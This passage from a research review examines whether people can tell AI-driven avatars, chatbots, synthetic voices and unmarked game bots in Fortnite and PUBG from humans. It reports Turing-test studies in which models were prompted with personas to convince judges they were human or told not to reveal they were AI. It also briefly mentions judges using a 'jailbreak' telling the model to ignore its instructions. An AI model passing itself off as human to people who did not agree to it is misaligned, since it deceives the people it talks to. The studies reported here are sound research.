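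Pauses are the clearest example of a cue whose meaning depends on what accompanies it. Thirteen participants took an empty delay as a sign that a computer was processing the question, and one remarked that nobody would need so long for something so simple. Nineteen took signs of thinking as human, mentioning shifts of gaze (17 people), body movements (10), fillers such as "umm" (4) and facial expressions (2). A very quick answer did not seem human to three people either, because they thought it showed that no thinking had taken place.

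These may have been good cues in this experiment. During the computer stretches, the figure played an idle loop until the experimenter pressed a button, so it showed only idle movement during any wait before an answer. During the live stretches, she saw only keywords from the script and had to compose the sentences herself, so her eyes may have wandered. But the recorded answers contained hesitations too, since the scripts included "uh", "hmm" and marked pauses. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often each sign appeared under each controller, so their figures show what people found persuasive but not which cues led them to the right answer.

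Three participants at least partly noticed how the computer-controlled figure worked. They thought it seemed human while it was answering and computer-controlled between answers, which fits how it was made, from recorded performances joined by a loop. One participant noticed that the figures did not acknowledge a returned wave, and said that "no one was reacting to me in real time". Waving back was a sensible test because a fixed recording cannot react to something unexpected. Follow-up questions would have been the most obvious test of this kind, but they were banned.

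Another participant thought that a person would not pause for the same length of time before every answer. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) tested a related idea with the humanoid robot iCub in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*. Participants worked in pairs, each doing a reaction task beside a robot. Either a program or the other member of the pair, who was in another room, controlled the robot's button presses. The program's reaction times fell within the human range but did not vary in a human pattern. Participants recognised the human controller more often than chance, yet the program also passed the test. People may therefore notice whether timing varies by a human amount without being sensitive to the exact pattern.

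Designers can also give software visible signs of thinking. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that natural fillers made the response time of language-model characters in VR seem better, while wait indicators and processing sounds did not. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) describes earlier research in which gestures during a delay made agents seem more natural and competent, though in another study spoken fillers made voice agents seem less intelligent. This research aimed to make delays tolerable, but a character that looks aside and says "hmm" while a language model prepares its reply also shows the behaviour that 19 of the 24 UCL participants considered human.

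### How firmly the first belief held

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that people updated their beliefs after a switch, but participants had little evidence that anything had changed. The switch replaced a woman's live performance with a recording of her giving the same sort of answer in the same voice, or the reverse. Participants had also just heard her voice on a video call, where she explained the study and practised the questions with them. Even when a computer controlled the whole conversation and participants had been told it was computer-controlled, their median rating afterwards was close to the middle of the scale.

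The researchers used recordings because they thought the speech and movement that software could generate at the time would have made the switch easy to detect, and they were probably right. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the gap in *Reality Check*. They showed 131 people animated speakers whose gestures came either from recordings of humans or from one of three AI models. People rated the recorded gestures as a better match for the speech, and the speakers who made them as more humanlike and likeable. The UCL result therefore shows that a belief about who controls a virtual human can survive a change that is hard to notice, but not whether it would survive a change to visibly artificial behaviour.

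The design also cannot show whether people relied on the experimenter's announcement, their impression of the first two answers, or both, because the two always agreed. In the small study in *React to This (RTT)*, by contrast, the researchers told all 20 participants that six animated characters acted by themselves, although a person was operating every one. At the end, nine participants still believed this and eight suspected a human operator. Of the other three, one gave no clear answer, one answer was lost to a video fault, and the paper does not report the third.

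The false announcement convinced about half of these people, even though a person controlled the characters' behaviour from the start. Some of those who believed it also had their own reasons. Three expected a human operator to do better than these characters did, and one thought the reaction times were too uniform. Network faults sometimes delayed the characters' responses, which made the operator less convincing. Nobody in the study received a true announcement or no announcement, so it is unclear how many would have reached the same conclusion without the false one.

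The lack of a significant change also doesn't show that there was no change, especially with 24 people. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, and correcting for several comparisons makes smaller effects even harder to detect.

The ratings moved in the direction we would expect if people updated their judgments of the controller. Among conversations that started with the computer, the median rating of the controller was 0.83 points higher when a person took over. Among those that started with a person, it was 0.50 points lower when the computer took over. Both comparisons had a corrected p value of 0.163. Given the correction that Zhang and colleagues used, one of the uncorrected values must have been about 0.08 and the other between 0.08 and 0.16. A single test of the later controller's effect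 across all four conversations would have been more sensitive and might well have given a significant result.

By the same rough measure, the starting controller made a difference of 1.5 to 1.8 points. Most likely, people did update, but gave the start of the conversation two or three times as much weight as the rest. Ratings near the middle may also reflect some updating, since they would be correct for a figure that had two controllers.

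Inattention does not seem to explain the result. Participants typically answered two or three of three memory questions correctly in every condition, so they were listening. Where they looked is less certain. In 25 of the 96 conversations, the eye tracker recorded no time looking at the figure during at least one of the two parts, and in eight of these the tracking had clearly failed. At the end of the session, the experimenter asked participants whether they had noticed any change of controller. Their answers would have been the most direct evidence, but the paper gives no tally of them.

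People also had little time to notice the change, since they heard only three short answers after the switch. They had no reason to expect a change until the video review, and even then one participant reasoned that each figure must have had a single controller. Longer conversations, or a warning beforehand, could make people more likely to revise their judgment of who controls a figure.

### Judging from gaze alone

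An experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues shows that judgements can change readily under other conditions. An animated face followed or avoided the participant's gaze. Participants knew that a person or a program could be controlling the eyes in any given round, and over 56 rounds their judgements varied with the face's behaviour, except when they thought their partner was competing with them.

Several differences could explain why these people responded to the behaviour while the UCL participants hardly did. These people expected the controller to vary, nobody told them who had control at the start of a round, and the face's behaviour ranged from always following their gaze to never doing so. The UCL participants were told definitely who had control, then saw a subtle change that they did not expect. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and an early belief may last mainly because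 people see no reason to reconsider it.

In the gaze experiment, what people had been told about their partner still affected how they interpreted its behaviour. For example, a supposedly helpful partner's averted gaze could be taken for a signal. The UCL participant who thought a delay might be a person thinking made a similar inference. Prior information also affected how well people could explain their verdicts. Only 10% of those who faced a supposedly competitive partner could name a specific criterion, compared with 46% for the partner who knew nothing of the task and 58% for the cooperative one.

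Pfeiffer and colleagues also found that, with the partner who knew nothing of the task, gaze-following influenced people who tended to answer quickly but had no significant effect on those who took longer. *Inferring Interactivity From Gaze Patterns During Triadic Person-Object-Agent Interactions* reports that people could tell when a figure's gaze was responding to them, but that their success did not predict how difficult they found the task. The researchers suggest that the judgement was at least partly intuitive.

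This is a reason for caution about the UCL video review, where participants had time to think and were asked to explain their reasons aloud. They may have named cues that made sense on reflection but relied on different ones during the conversation. The gaze experiment captured quicker judgements but could not test whether they were accurate.

### Human and AI control of the same robot

Unlike the UCL experiment, *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026) used generated behaviour. Its system let either a person or AI control a humanoid robot with a screen for a face. Under human control, the person's speech, expressions and arm movements passed directly to the robot. Under AI control, one model produced the replies, another converted them to speech in a cloned voice, and others animated the face and hands. The robot had the same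 face and voice identity in both cases.

Fifty people recruited online watched eight clips, each about 5 to 40 seconds long, and rated each from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for human and AI control differed by 0.34 points. Li and colleagues then ran an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out a difference larger than their chosen limit of two points in either direction. They could, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.98 to 1.67. This is better evidence of similarity than a non-significant result alone.

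The limits are fairly wide, however. Two points is a tenth of the scale, which would be 0.6 points on the UCL study's scale from 1 to 7. The later controller's apparent effects in that study, 0.83 and 0.50, were about this size, so an equivalence test with comparable limits probably would not have shown that the UCL participants failed to update.

Li and colleagues report the difference between the two kinds of control but not the average rating for each. A difference near zero could arise if people took the robot for human-controlled in most clips, took it for AI-controlled in most clips, or disagreed throughout. With only eight clips, the result may also depend on which exchanges the researchers recorded.

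People gave much the same reasons as in the UCL review. They took rigid timing, repeated movements and mismatches between speech, face and gesture as signs of AI, and well-coordinated behaviour as a sign of a human. But they were watching somebody else's interaction. Unlike a person who met the robot face to face, they could not interrupt it, ask it something unexpected or wave to see whether it waved back.

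## AI-driven avatars that talk: tests in text and speech

The computer-controlled figures in the UCL interviews could only play recordings. An avatar connected to a language model can answer whatever people ask, so they can judge it by its words, voice and timing as well as its movements. Researchers have mostly tested words and voices in separate experiments, usually without an avatar.

### How a talking avatar works

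Many talking avatars are chains of separate programs. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ELLMA-T*, describe an English tutor of this kind that they built for VRChat, a social VR platform. A learner wearing a headset speaks to the tutor's avatar, and the system goes through these steps:

1. A program waits for the end of the learner's turn, which it takes to be two seconds of silence.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into text.
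3. A language model, GPT-4, receives the text along with the conversation so far and writes a reply.
4. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud in a stock voice.
5. The avatar moves. GPT-4 looks for emotional keywords in what the learner said, and the system picks a facial expression and gesture that mirror the emotion.

The language model and speech programs run outside VRChat and control the avatar through OSC, a message format that VRChat accepts from other software. The designers make the animations beforehand, so the avatar's movements come from a fixed set, even though its words are new each time.

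Pan and colleagues first described the whole lesson in one prompt, but GPT-4 mixed up the order of the steps and sometimes restarted one at random. They then wrote a separate prompt for each stage and another for deciding when to move to the next one.

A chain loses information between its parts. The transcript keeps the learner's words but drops the tone of voice, and the synthesiser receives little or no information about the situation in which the reply is spoken. A speech-to-speech model avoids this by producing sound directly from sound.

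Twelve international graduate students tried the tutor ELLMA-T for 15 minutes each. They all knew it was an AI, so their remarks describe how the conversation felt, not who they thought controlled it. ELLMA-T greeted one student with "Namaste" after he mentioned India, and he said afterwards that it was like talking to someone in person, "so it's not an AI for me right now". Another found its feedback robotic and compared the experience to typing into a computer. A third liked getting feedback from a machine because neither side had to worry about hurt feelings.

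### Delay and how to cover it

*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) cites research that puts the average gap between speakers' turns in spoken English at about 0.24 seconds. People manage this by planning their answer before the other person finishes. ELLMA-T waits until the learner has been silent for two seconds, about eight times the usual gap, before it begins its reply, and the other steps add to the delay. A shorter wait would make it interrupt learners who pause to find a word.

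The language model can add a long delay if it reasons before it answers. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents that can listen and speak at the same time, suggests how much worse they do at tasks when they have to keep up with a conversation. With clean audio and no interruptions, the agents completed 31% to 51% of customer-service tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% in text, where it could reason for as long as it needed.

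Arora and colleagues tested ways of covering the delay before a character replies. Eighteen people each had four conversations in a virtual café with "Alex", a character that used a language model and the same kind of chain as ELLMA-T. Alex played a childhood friend, and in each conversation the participant had to find out four facts about Alex's life. Replies took about two seconds on average in all four conversations, but Alex filled the wait differently in each. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

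| During the wait | How alive Alex seemed | How humanlike Alex seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard idle movement | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| A loading spinner above the head | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| A spoken filler such as "hmm" | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Tapping fingers, or folding arms and looking around | 4.22 | 3.83 |

Alex seemed significantly more alive with gestures than with the spinner or the fillers, and significantly more humanlike than with the spinner. People also found gestures less distracting than the spinner or the fillers. Arora and colleagues conclude that the spinner made the character seem less human, but that holds only in comparison with gestures. Neither the spinner nor the gestures differed significantly from idle movement in how alive or humanlike Alex seemed, which is unsurprising with 18 people.

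The fillers may have done poorly because the system picked them at random from 24 recordings, regardless of what the participant had just said. Earlier VR research that found natural fillers helpful had combined speech with gestures, so the gestures may have produced much of the benefit.

Nobody asked the participants whether a person or software controlled Alex, so the ratings do not show that gestures would help an avatar pass as human. But they fit with the UCL interviews, where many people took visible thinking during a pause as a sign of a person. One of Alex's visitors said "it felt polite to wait" when the character looked thoughtful.

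Delay is becoming less of a problem. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that voice models now respond at conversational speed, but that regular users can still tell something isn't quite right.

### A text test with two partners at once

A text test shows how human the words seem without a voice. In Jones and Bergen (2026), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the person. The paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, was first released as a preprint in 2025. In their earlier GPT-4 test, each judge had only one partner.

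The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person was the judge in four games and the hidden human in four others. The judge had a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one partner on each side, and up to five minutes to decide. The software's messages were delayed according to their length, so that instant replies would not reveal which partner it was. A typical conversation had eight messages.

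The table shows how often judges picked the software as the human. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program, served as a check that judges could recognise a weak imitation.

| Software | Prolific | Students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
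| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Judges had to pick which of two partners was human, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They chose the real person only 27% of the time when the alternative was GPT-4.5 with a persona, so they were evidently responding to a real difference but misreading it. Their sensitivity (d′, which for pairs is √2 times the z value of the share correct) was about −0.9 against this version of GPT-4.5 and about 1.0 against ELIZA.

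Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than an ordinary person does. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

### What the persona changed

The prompt without a persona contained instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that the model was human, along with background such as recent news and, for the student games, current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. This raised the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human from 36% to 73%. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen said that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

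The persona was also the best of five prompts that Jones and Bergen had tried on seven models, so a designer's untested persona might do worse. The human partners had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like a slangy 19-year-old.

GPT-4o's low score is probably due more to its instructions than to the model itself. It took part only without a persona. In an earlier one-partner test, where it had a persona, people judged it human 77% of the time.

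Giving judges more time made little difference. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa-3.1 had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the five-minute test, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, but the drop could easily be chance.

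### Questions and reasons that went with correct verdicts

Judges made small talk in 61% of the games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether their partner was human. They asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few people did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models have learned from a great deal of writing about being human.

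The strange messages may have exposed the software, or good judges may have happened to send them. Jones and Bergen also averaged accuracy over all the games in which a judge used a given approach, including games against ELIZA. Some judges may have started typing nonsense because ELIZA's replies had already made them suspicious.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned language style (27%), such as typing errors, and conversational flow (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited how a partner handled questions or that a partner didn't know something. Ignorance is a reasonable sign that a partner is human rather than a language model, though a designer can instruct the model to feign it.

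The students did better than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question. This may be because they attended the same university as their human partners and could ask about slang or places to eat on campus. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not reliably help.

### The speech-to-speech test

Software has had more difficulty passing as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that people can talk to aloud. They call all nine speech-to-speech systems, but some probably converted speech to text, generated a written reply and then read it out, since the list includes models known mainly for text, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.

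Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with the systems, most of them 20 to 60 seconds long. In pilot recordings, the systems had often announced that they were AI assistants. The volunteers therefore opened some conversations with a personal opinion. In others, they gave the system a role, such as a taxi driver or the speaker's mother, and told it not to mention that it was an AI. Li and colleagues discarded any recordings in which the system still mentioned it, which must have raised the pass rates.

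In an online game with points and a leaderboard, 397 judges listened to the recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Some recordings were of two humans, and in others speech synthesis read both sides of a script. The table shows how often judges thought the second speaker was human.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 87% | 70% |
| Best speech-to-speech system | 31% (Kimi-K1.5) | 23% (GPT-4o) |
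| Worst speech-to-speech system | 7% (Qwen3) | 10% (ChatGLM) |
| Best synthetic voice reading a script | 38% (Nari Dia) | 37% (Spark-TTS) |

None of the systems passed in either language, but the English figures seem to be based on few judgements. Across both languages, judges recognised human speakers about 70% of the time, almost exactly the Chinese rate, so English recordings can have made up only a small part of the roughly 920 judgements of human speakers. The 87% rate for English may come from a few dozen judgements or fewer. The Chinese figures give a sensitivity of about 1.3 for the best system, about the same as for the bots in the first BotPrize.

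### What gave speech away

Li and colleagues asked 36 graduate students who specialised in AI to rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to humans in remembering what the other speaker had said, making logical sense and pronouncing words correctly. They scored worse on rhythm and intonation, which were too regular, and on stress, which was too weak on important words or fell on the wrong ones. They also seldom said "um", hedged with words like "probably" or made breathing sounds, and their voices carried little emotion.

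The systems also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and their sentences sounded written rather than spoken. For example, when someone mentioned a plan to spend five days in Korea, a system might answer, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on the five-point scale. The final ratings may therefore partly reflect how the experts expected a machine to sound.

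In the scripted recordings, synthetic voices read dialogue that Li and colleagues had taken from human conversations or had asked GPT-4o to write in a natural style with a few fillers. These recordings passed more often than most of the systems that had to hold a conversation, which is separate evidence that what the systems said probably counted against them, as well as how they sounded.

The systems might have done worse in live conversation, because Li and colleagues removed two likely cues. They evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid any delay. They also left out many of the human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems could not yet interrupt like that.

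The speech results differ from the text results partly because the systems had different instructions. Nobody gave the speech systems the slangy persona that worked so well for GPT-4.5. Without a persona, GPT-4o was already easy to detect in text, with a sensitivity of about 1.1, compared with about 1.3 in Chinese speech. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different judges and formats, but it suggests that voice may not have been GPT-4o's main weakness.

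People more familiar with AI were better at judging speech, though not text. The most experienced listeners were right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%. Perhaps people can learn to recognise synthetic speech by hearing a lot of it. If so, they will soon notice a flaw that many products share.

### Newer voices

More recent synthetic speech still sounds less human than recordings of people. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, November 2026) compared six commercial systems with actors who had improvised customer-service calls. The systems read the actors' lines word for word, so only the delivery differed. Listeners heard the caller's previous line and then both versions over a simulated telephone connection. They chose the synthetic version as sounding more like a real person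 19% of the time on average, and less than half the time for every system. The average corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.2.

A different group of listeners said whether they would rather talk to the synthetic version or the actor. They chose the synthetic version 36% of the time, but they chose one system, Cartesia's, 49% of the time, about as often as the actors. An avatar's voice can evidently be pleasant enough to talk to without sounding human.

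In a separate comparison of the systems with one another, Girard and colleagues found that faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses were associated with sounding human. Each system offered several voices, which differed from one another nearly as much as the systems did. The results of testing an avatar with a single voice, such as ELLMA-T, may therefore depend as much on that voice as on the technology.

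Better synthetic voices may also make people doubt real ones. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells voice security, summarises a study of 1,768 people and 138 voice systems by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. Overall accuracy hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but recognition of real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. If half the recordings were real in both years, detection of fake voices must have risen from about 73% to 78%. Sensitivity would then have stayed at around 1.2 while bias moved from zero to about 0.2 towards "AI", meaning that people became quicker to call a voice AI but no better at telling real from fake. A human player who speaks into a poor microphone may therefore be mistaken for an AI more often.

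Girard and colleagues tested single lines, and their listeners could not reply. No later study has come to light in which people talk live with a current voice model and then judge whether it was human.

### From a test to a group of avatars

The rates from the text test do not directly predict how often an avatar would pass as human in a virtual world. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, but someone who meets a single avatar cannot make that comparison. The judges also knew that exactly one of their two partners was software and spent five minutes focused on working out which, whereas most visitors to a social world are there to do something else.

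Software should find it easier in some ways to pass as human in casual company. Casual conversation is largely small talk, which revealed little in the text test. The messages associated with accurate verdicts would seem odd or rude among strangers. An avatar in a group can also stay quiet while others talk, which gives people less to judge. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues' covert group chats, where people's sensitivity was near zero, but those groups used text, worked on a set task and had no avatars.

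Other features of group life make it harder for the software to pass as human. Regular visitors to a world share memories and private jokes, just as the San Diego students shared a campus. They may also spend hours with the same avatar over many evenings, while the longest text test lasted 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last an hour or more.

Spoken conversation in a group is especially difficult for a chain of programs. ELLMA-T waits for two seconds of silence before it responds, and in a lively group somebody else will usually have spoken by then. If the wait is much shorter, the avatar will talk over people. It also has to work out who is speaking and whether the remark was meant for it, which it doesn't have to do in a lesson with one learner. Li and colleagues' test had only two speakers and few interruptions, so it did not measure these skills.

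An avatar can also make mistakes with its body, since its mouth, eyes and gestures have to match what it says. But one learner who used ELLMA-T hardly looked at how the tutor moved, so people absorbed in a conversation may miss such mistakes.

There is no known study in which people met an avatar run by a current language model in a shared virtual world, without being told it was an AI, and were then asked who or what they thought controlled it. ELLMA-T's users knew it was an AI. In the text and speech tests, the partners had no avatars, and the models used have since been superseded. It is therefore unknown how often unwarned players would take today's AI-driven talking avatars for human, or how often they would recognise one another as human.

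## Bots in player slots in Fortnite, PUBG and similar games

Outside experiments, people probably meet undeclared AI-driven avatars most often in commercial games. In a battle royale such as *Fortnite* or *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, up to about 100 players land on a map and fight until one player or team is left. The operator can fill some of the player slots with unmarked bots. Opponents may see each other for only a few seconds, so players have much less to judge by than the students in *Don't Starve Together* had.

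### Why operators add bots

The publishers say bots help weaker players. In its *Fortnite Matchmaking Update* (2019), Epic Games announced bots that would "behave similarly to normal players" and give people a better way to improve. Players would face fewer of them as their skill grew, and none in competitive modes. According to Blazewicz's *PUBG Players Outraged by Introduction of Bots*, PUBG's developers gave a similar reason in 2020 when they brought bots from the console version to PC.

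Bots can make a game much easier. When 100 people each play for themselves, the average player wins one match in 100 and eliminates just under one opponent per match. If bots that never win or eliminate anybody replace 75 of those people, the average human, without playing any better, wins one match in 25 and eliminates nearly four opponents per match.

Bots can also shorten queues by filling empty places when too few people of similar skill want the same mode in the same region at the same time. Dexerto's *Fortnite’s bot-free mode is full of bots according to major leakers* gives this as the original purpose of *Fortnite*'s bots, though Epic didn't mention queues in its 2019 announcement. Patrick Hearn of Digital Trends objected that the nostalgic mode *Fortnite OG* had 1.3 million people online at once, more than enough to fill its matches. Even with that many players, there could still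 be too few beginners in one region late at night.

The idea that PUBG added bots to shorten queues has little support, at least in 2020. Researchers who studied the introduction of bots found no significant change in how long players waited between matches, and almost no matches had failed to start for lack of people. The game may have changed since. Inven Global's *Are There Bots in PUBG?* lists off-peak hours as a time when players are likely to meet bots, along with losing streaks and the first matches after a break.

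### How a bot appears to other players

A bot has a name and a body like any other player's and takes one of the places in the match. Eliminating it adds to a player's elimination total. Epic Games' *Matchmaking, Bots, Controls, and The Combine Update* (2019) lists some differences between bots and human players. People could not form a party with bots, and the match would end once the last human was out. The bots could not yet drive vehicles or "do 90s", a fast way of building upwards while turning.

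Epic also changed the game so that people eliminated by a bot then watch another remaining player instead of that bot. They can't watch the bot for long as a result, but someone who knows the rule can infer that the shooter was a bot when the camera shows a different player.

Epic has published little about bots since 2019. Its support page *Are there bots in Fortnite?* answers the question only by linking to the two posts from that year. PUBG gives players more information, because its match records identify the bots after each match.

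### What happened when PUBG added bots

*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, examines how players responded to the bots. The University of Florida's article on the study, *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (July 2026), reports that players spent about 50% more time in the game and that team play with friends rose by about 28%.

The researchers had records of 3,798 players of the PC version over 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. One group met bots at some point and from then on played only in matches that included bots, while the other played only against humans. The model controlled for each player's usual level of activity and for anything that affected all players in a given week, such as the start of the pandemic.

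George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) gives more exact percentages than the Florida release. The table lists them with two other estimates the researchers made from the same data.

| Weekly change for players who met bots | Publicised estimate | Poisson model | Estimate without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | +16.7% | +78.1% | +0.25 matches |
| Playing time | +49.3% | – | +2.5 minutes |
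| Matches with friends | +8.8% | +82.9% | +0.13 matches |
| Time with friends | +27.7% | – | +1.5 minutes |

The publicised percentages appear to be coefficients from a model of the logarithm of each quantity, read directly as percentages. The researchers warn in the *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* that such readings are unreliable when many values are zero, as they are here. The Poisson model, which suits counts with many zeros, gives much larger percentages for the number of matches.

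The increase in minutes is tiny because most people in the sample hardly played. Those who later met bots had averaged about three minutes a week beforehand, so they must have skipped most weeks. The "50% more time" therefore reflects occasional players coming back a little more often, and is little evidence of how bots affect people who play every evening.

Part of the increase also follows from how the researchers defined the groups. A player's exposure began in the week of their first match with bots, so every exposed player necessarily played that week. The share of matches played with friends rose by 33 percentage points in that first week, but by only 8 to 11 points in each of the following eight weeks. The later figures are better evidence of a lasting effect.

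Players were not randomly assigned to the groups, and people who wanted only human opponents could choose other modes. The researchers checked for bias and found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the bots arrived, that the results held when they matched players with similar histories, and that past activity did not consistently predict who would meet bots or when. But the main comparison left out people who tried matches with bots and then went back to human-only ones. In a separate analysis of these people, the estimated effect on time with friends was about an eighth as large as for those who stayed. Bots may well have encouraged people to play, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect on time with friends seems to depend on who stayed.

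### Whether PUBG players knew which opponents were bots

Players knew that some opponents in these matches were bots. According to the Florida release, they had no way to tell which. According to the appendices, they typically could not tell during a match, before the records became available. This is based on interviews with ten players who had each played at least ten matches with bots and ten without. One said, "Usually, I cannot tell AI players from human players." Another found it hard during play but could check the records afterwards.

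This study is weak evidence about perception because nobody asked players after an encounter whether they thought their opponent was a bot or a human. It doesn't report how often players mistook bots for humans or recognised human opponents as human. Attentive players might have noticed a difference in range, since bots eliminated opponents from an average of 2.7 virtual metres away and more than 92% of human players had a longer average. A player shot from far away could therefore reasonably have suspected a human.

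The researchers think the bots work because players can't be sure which opponents are human. Yang argues that beating an opponent who might be human feels like an achievement, and that players would value the win less if the AI were obvious. According to the appendices, the uncertainty could also have the opposite effect, since players who cannot tell might attribute all their successes to bots.

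To test their explanation, the researchers measured players' confidence by the distance from which they eliminated opponents, and their responsibility towards the team by their assists to teammates. Both measures rose after bots arrived, but they could have risen because the opponents were easier to hit. In interviews, the researchers asked whether people would rather keep playing after several matches with eliminations or several without. Everyone chose the matches with eliminations, which shows that people like to succeed but not that they need to believe their victims were human. Comparing marked and unmarked bots of equal skill would test that directly, but this study had no marked bots.

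### Counting the humans in a Fortnite match

*Fortnite* players have tried to measure how many of their opponents are bots. Many of the published counts come from a leaker called AllyJax, who used The Dub, a program on the chat service Discord. It counts the players connected to a game server, which gives the number of humans but doesn't show which avatars they control. Dexerto's *Fortnite OG tests reveal how many bots are in matches* reports that AllyJax found at most 12 humans per 100-player match in *Fortnite OG* in December 2024, across several lobbies and regions. The program carries a warning that its numbers may not be exact.

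Other counts vary widely. Engadget's *OG Fortnite may have as many as 92 bots per match* reports AllyJax's later claim that Epic had cut the minimum number of real players in that mode from 25 to as few as 8. Insider Gaming reports a claim by other data miners that bots took about 90 places in matches for low-skilled players but only ten in matches for high-skilled ones. If so, players of different skill levels could give quite different but accurate accounts of the same game.

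A larger dispute broke out in August 2026, at the start of the fourth season of *Fortnite*'s Chapter 7. *Epic ma problemy?* (Berlik, 2026) describes statistics that a fan called Au5la published from a Discord program. By that count, a typical match in earlier seasons had about 58 to 65 real players, while some matches in the new season had only about 25. Epic has not confirmed the figures.

These numbers compare typical matches in earlier seasons with only some of the matches in the new one, so the typical match may not have lost more than half its humans. The matches with 25 humans may have been for beginners, and counts that low may have occurred in earlier seasons too. AllyJax had also reported 25 as the minimum for *Fortnite OG*, so it could be a minimum that Epic sets for matches with few human players.

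For a person in one of those matches with 25 humans, though, about 76% of the other avatars are bots, compared with 35% to 42% in the earlier seasons. An impression that an opponent is human is therefore much less reliable. Berlik also notes that the bots are usually weak and that the share of real players rises towards the end of a match, so an opponent in the last few minutes is more likely to be human than one at the start.

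The August counts describe an older version of the game. The season was due to end on 1 November (Kicevski, 2026, *Fortnite Chapter 7 Season 4 Will End on November 1*). On 5 December, Epic replaced the chapter with *Fortnite Infinite*, in which the winner of one match drops into another (Aurum, 2026, *Fortnite Infinite Is Live*).

An operator's assurance that a game mode has no bots may not be reliable. In July 2025, Epic launched an "Expert" version of *Fortnite OG* that it had presented as free of bots, and leakers soon claimed that its matches were full of them. Spilled.gg's *Data miners expose Fortnite bot-free mode actually contains dozens of AI opponents* mentions a report that Epic issued a fix shortly afterwards, so the bots may have been there by mistake. Players of the team shooter *Marvel Rivals* also complained of undeclared bots in 2025, but no comparable count has been found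 for that game.

### How players try to pick out the bots

Players cannot tell from a count whether the avatar in front of them is a bot, so they look for other signs, such as names that recur across matches, profiles with little or no history, and opponents who stand still or shoot badly. How well these signs work depends on whether players can check their guesses. *PUBG*'s records let players look up each suspect after the match and learn from their mistakes. *Fortnite* players have little feedback apart from the camera switch, so they may keep using a bad rule for years.

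Under the rules Epic described in 2019, only humans could drive vehicles, so driving showed that a player was human, but a player on foot could be either a human or a bot. This sign would no longer work if bots gained the ability to drive, and Epic said at the time that it wanted to see how capable it could make them.

Easy wins are a weaker clue. The Inven Global writer, who admits to a "modestly bad aim", becomes suspicious after eliminating a good part of the lobby alone. That is a sensible reason to suspect that the match contains bots, since an average player rarely beats a dozen people in a row. It is a much less reliable way to tell whether any single opponent is a bot, because human beginners also miss, hesitate and die quickly.

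Smeddinck's *User perceptions of player substitution with Deep Player Behavior Models* describes a study in *Korona:Nemesis*, an online action game that researchers made for the purpose and released on Steam. When a player disconnected, a bot trained on player behaviour took over. The other players could not tell these bots from the humans they replaced, although they did detect more conventional bots. Signs that expose today's weak bots may therefore not reveal bots that learn from people, as laboratory studies of movement also suggest.

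There is no reliable count of how often players in these games wrongly accuse a human of being a bot, but the mistake is probably common, as it was in *Don't Starve Together*. In *Fortnite*, the people accused would mostly be beginners, whom the bots are supposed to help and who cannot easily prove during a fight that they are human.

### Help for beginners or false company

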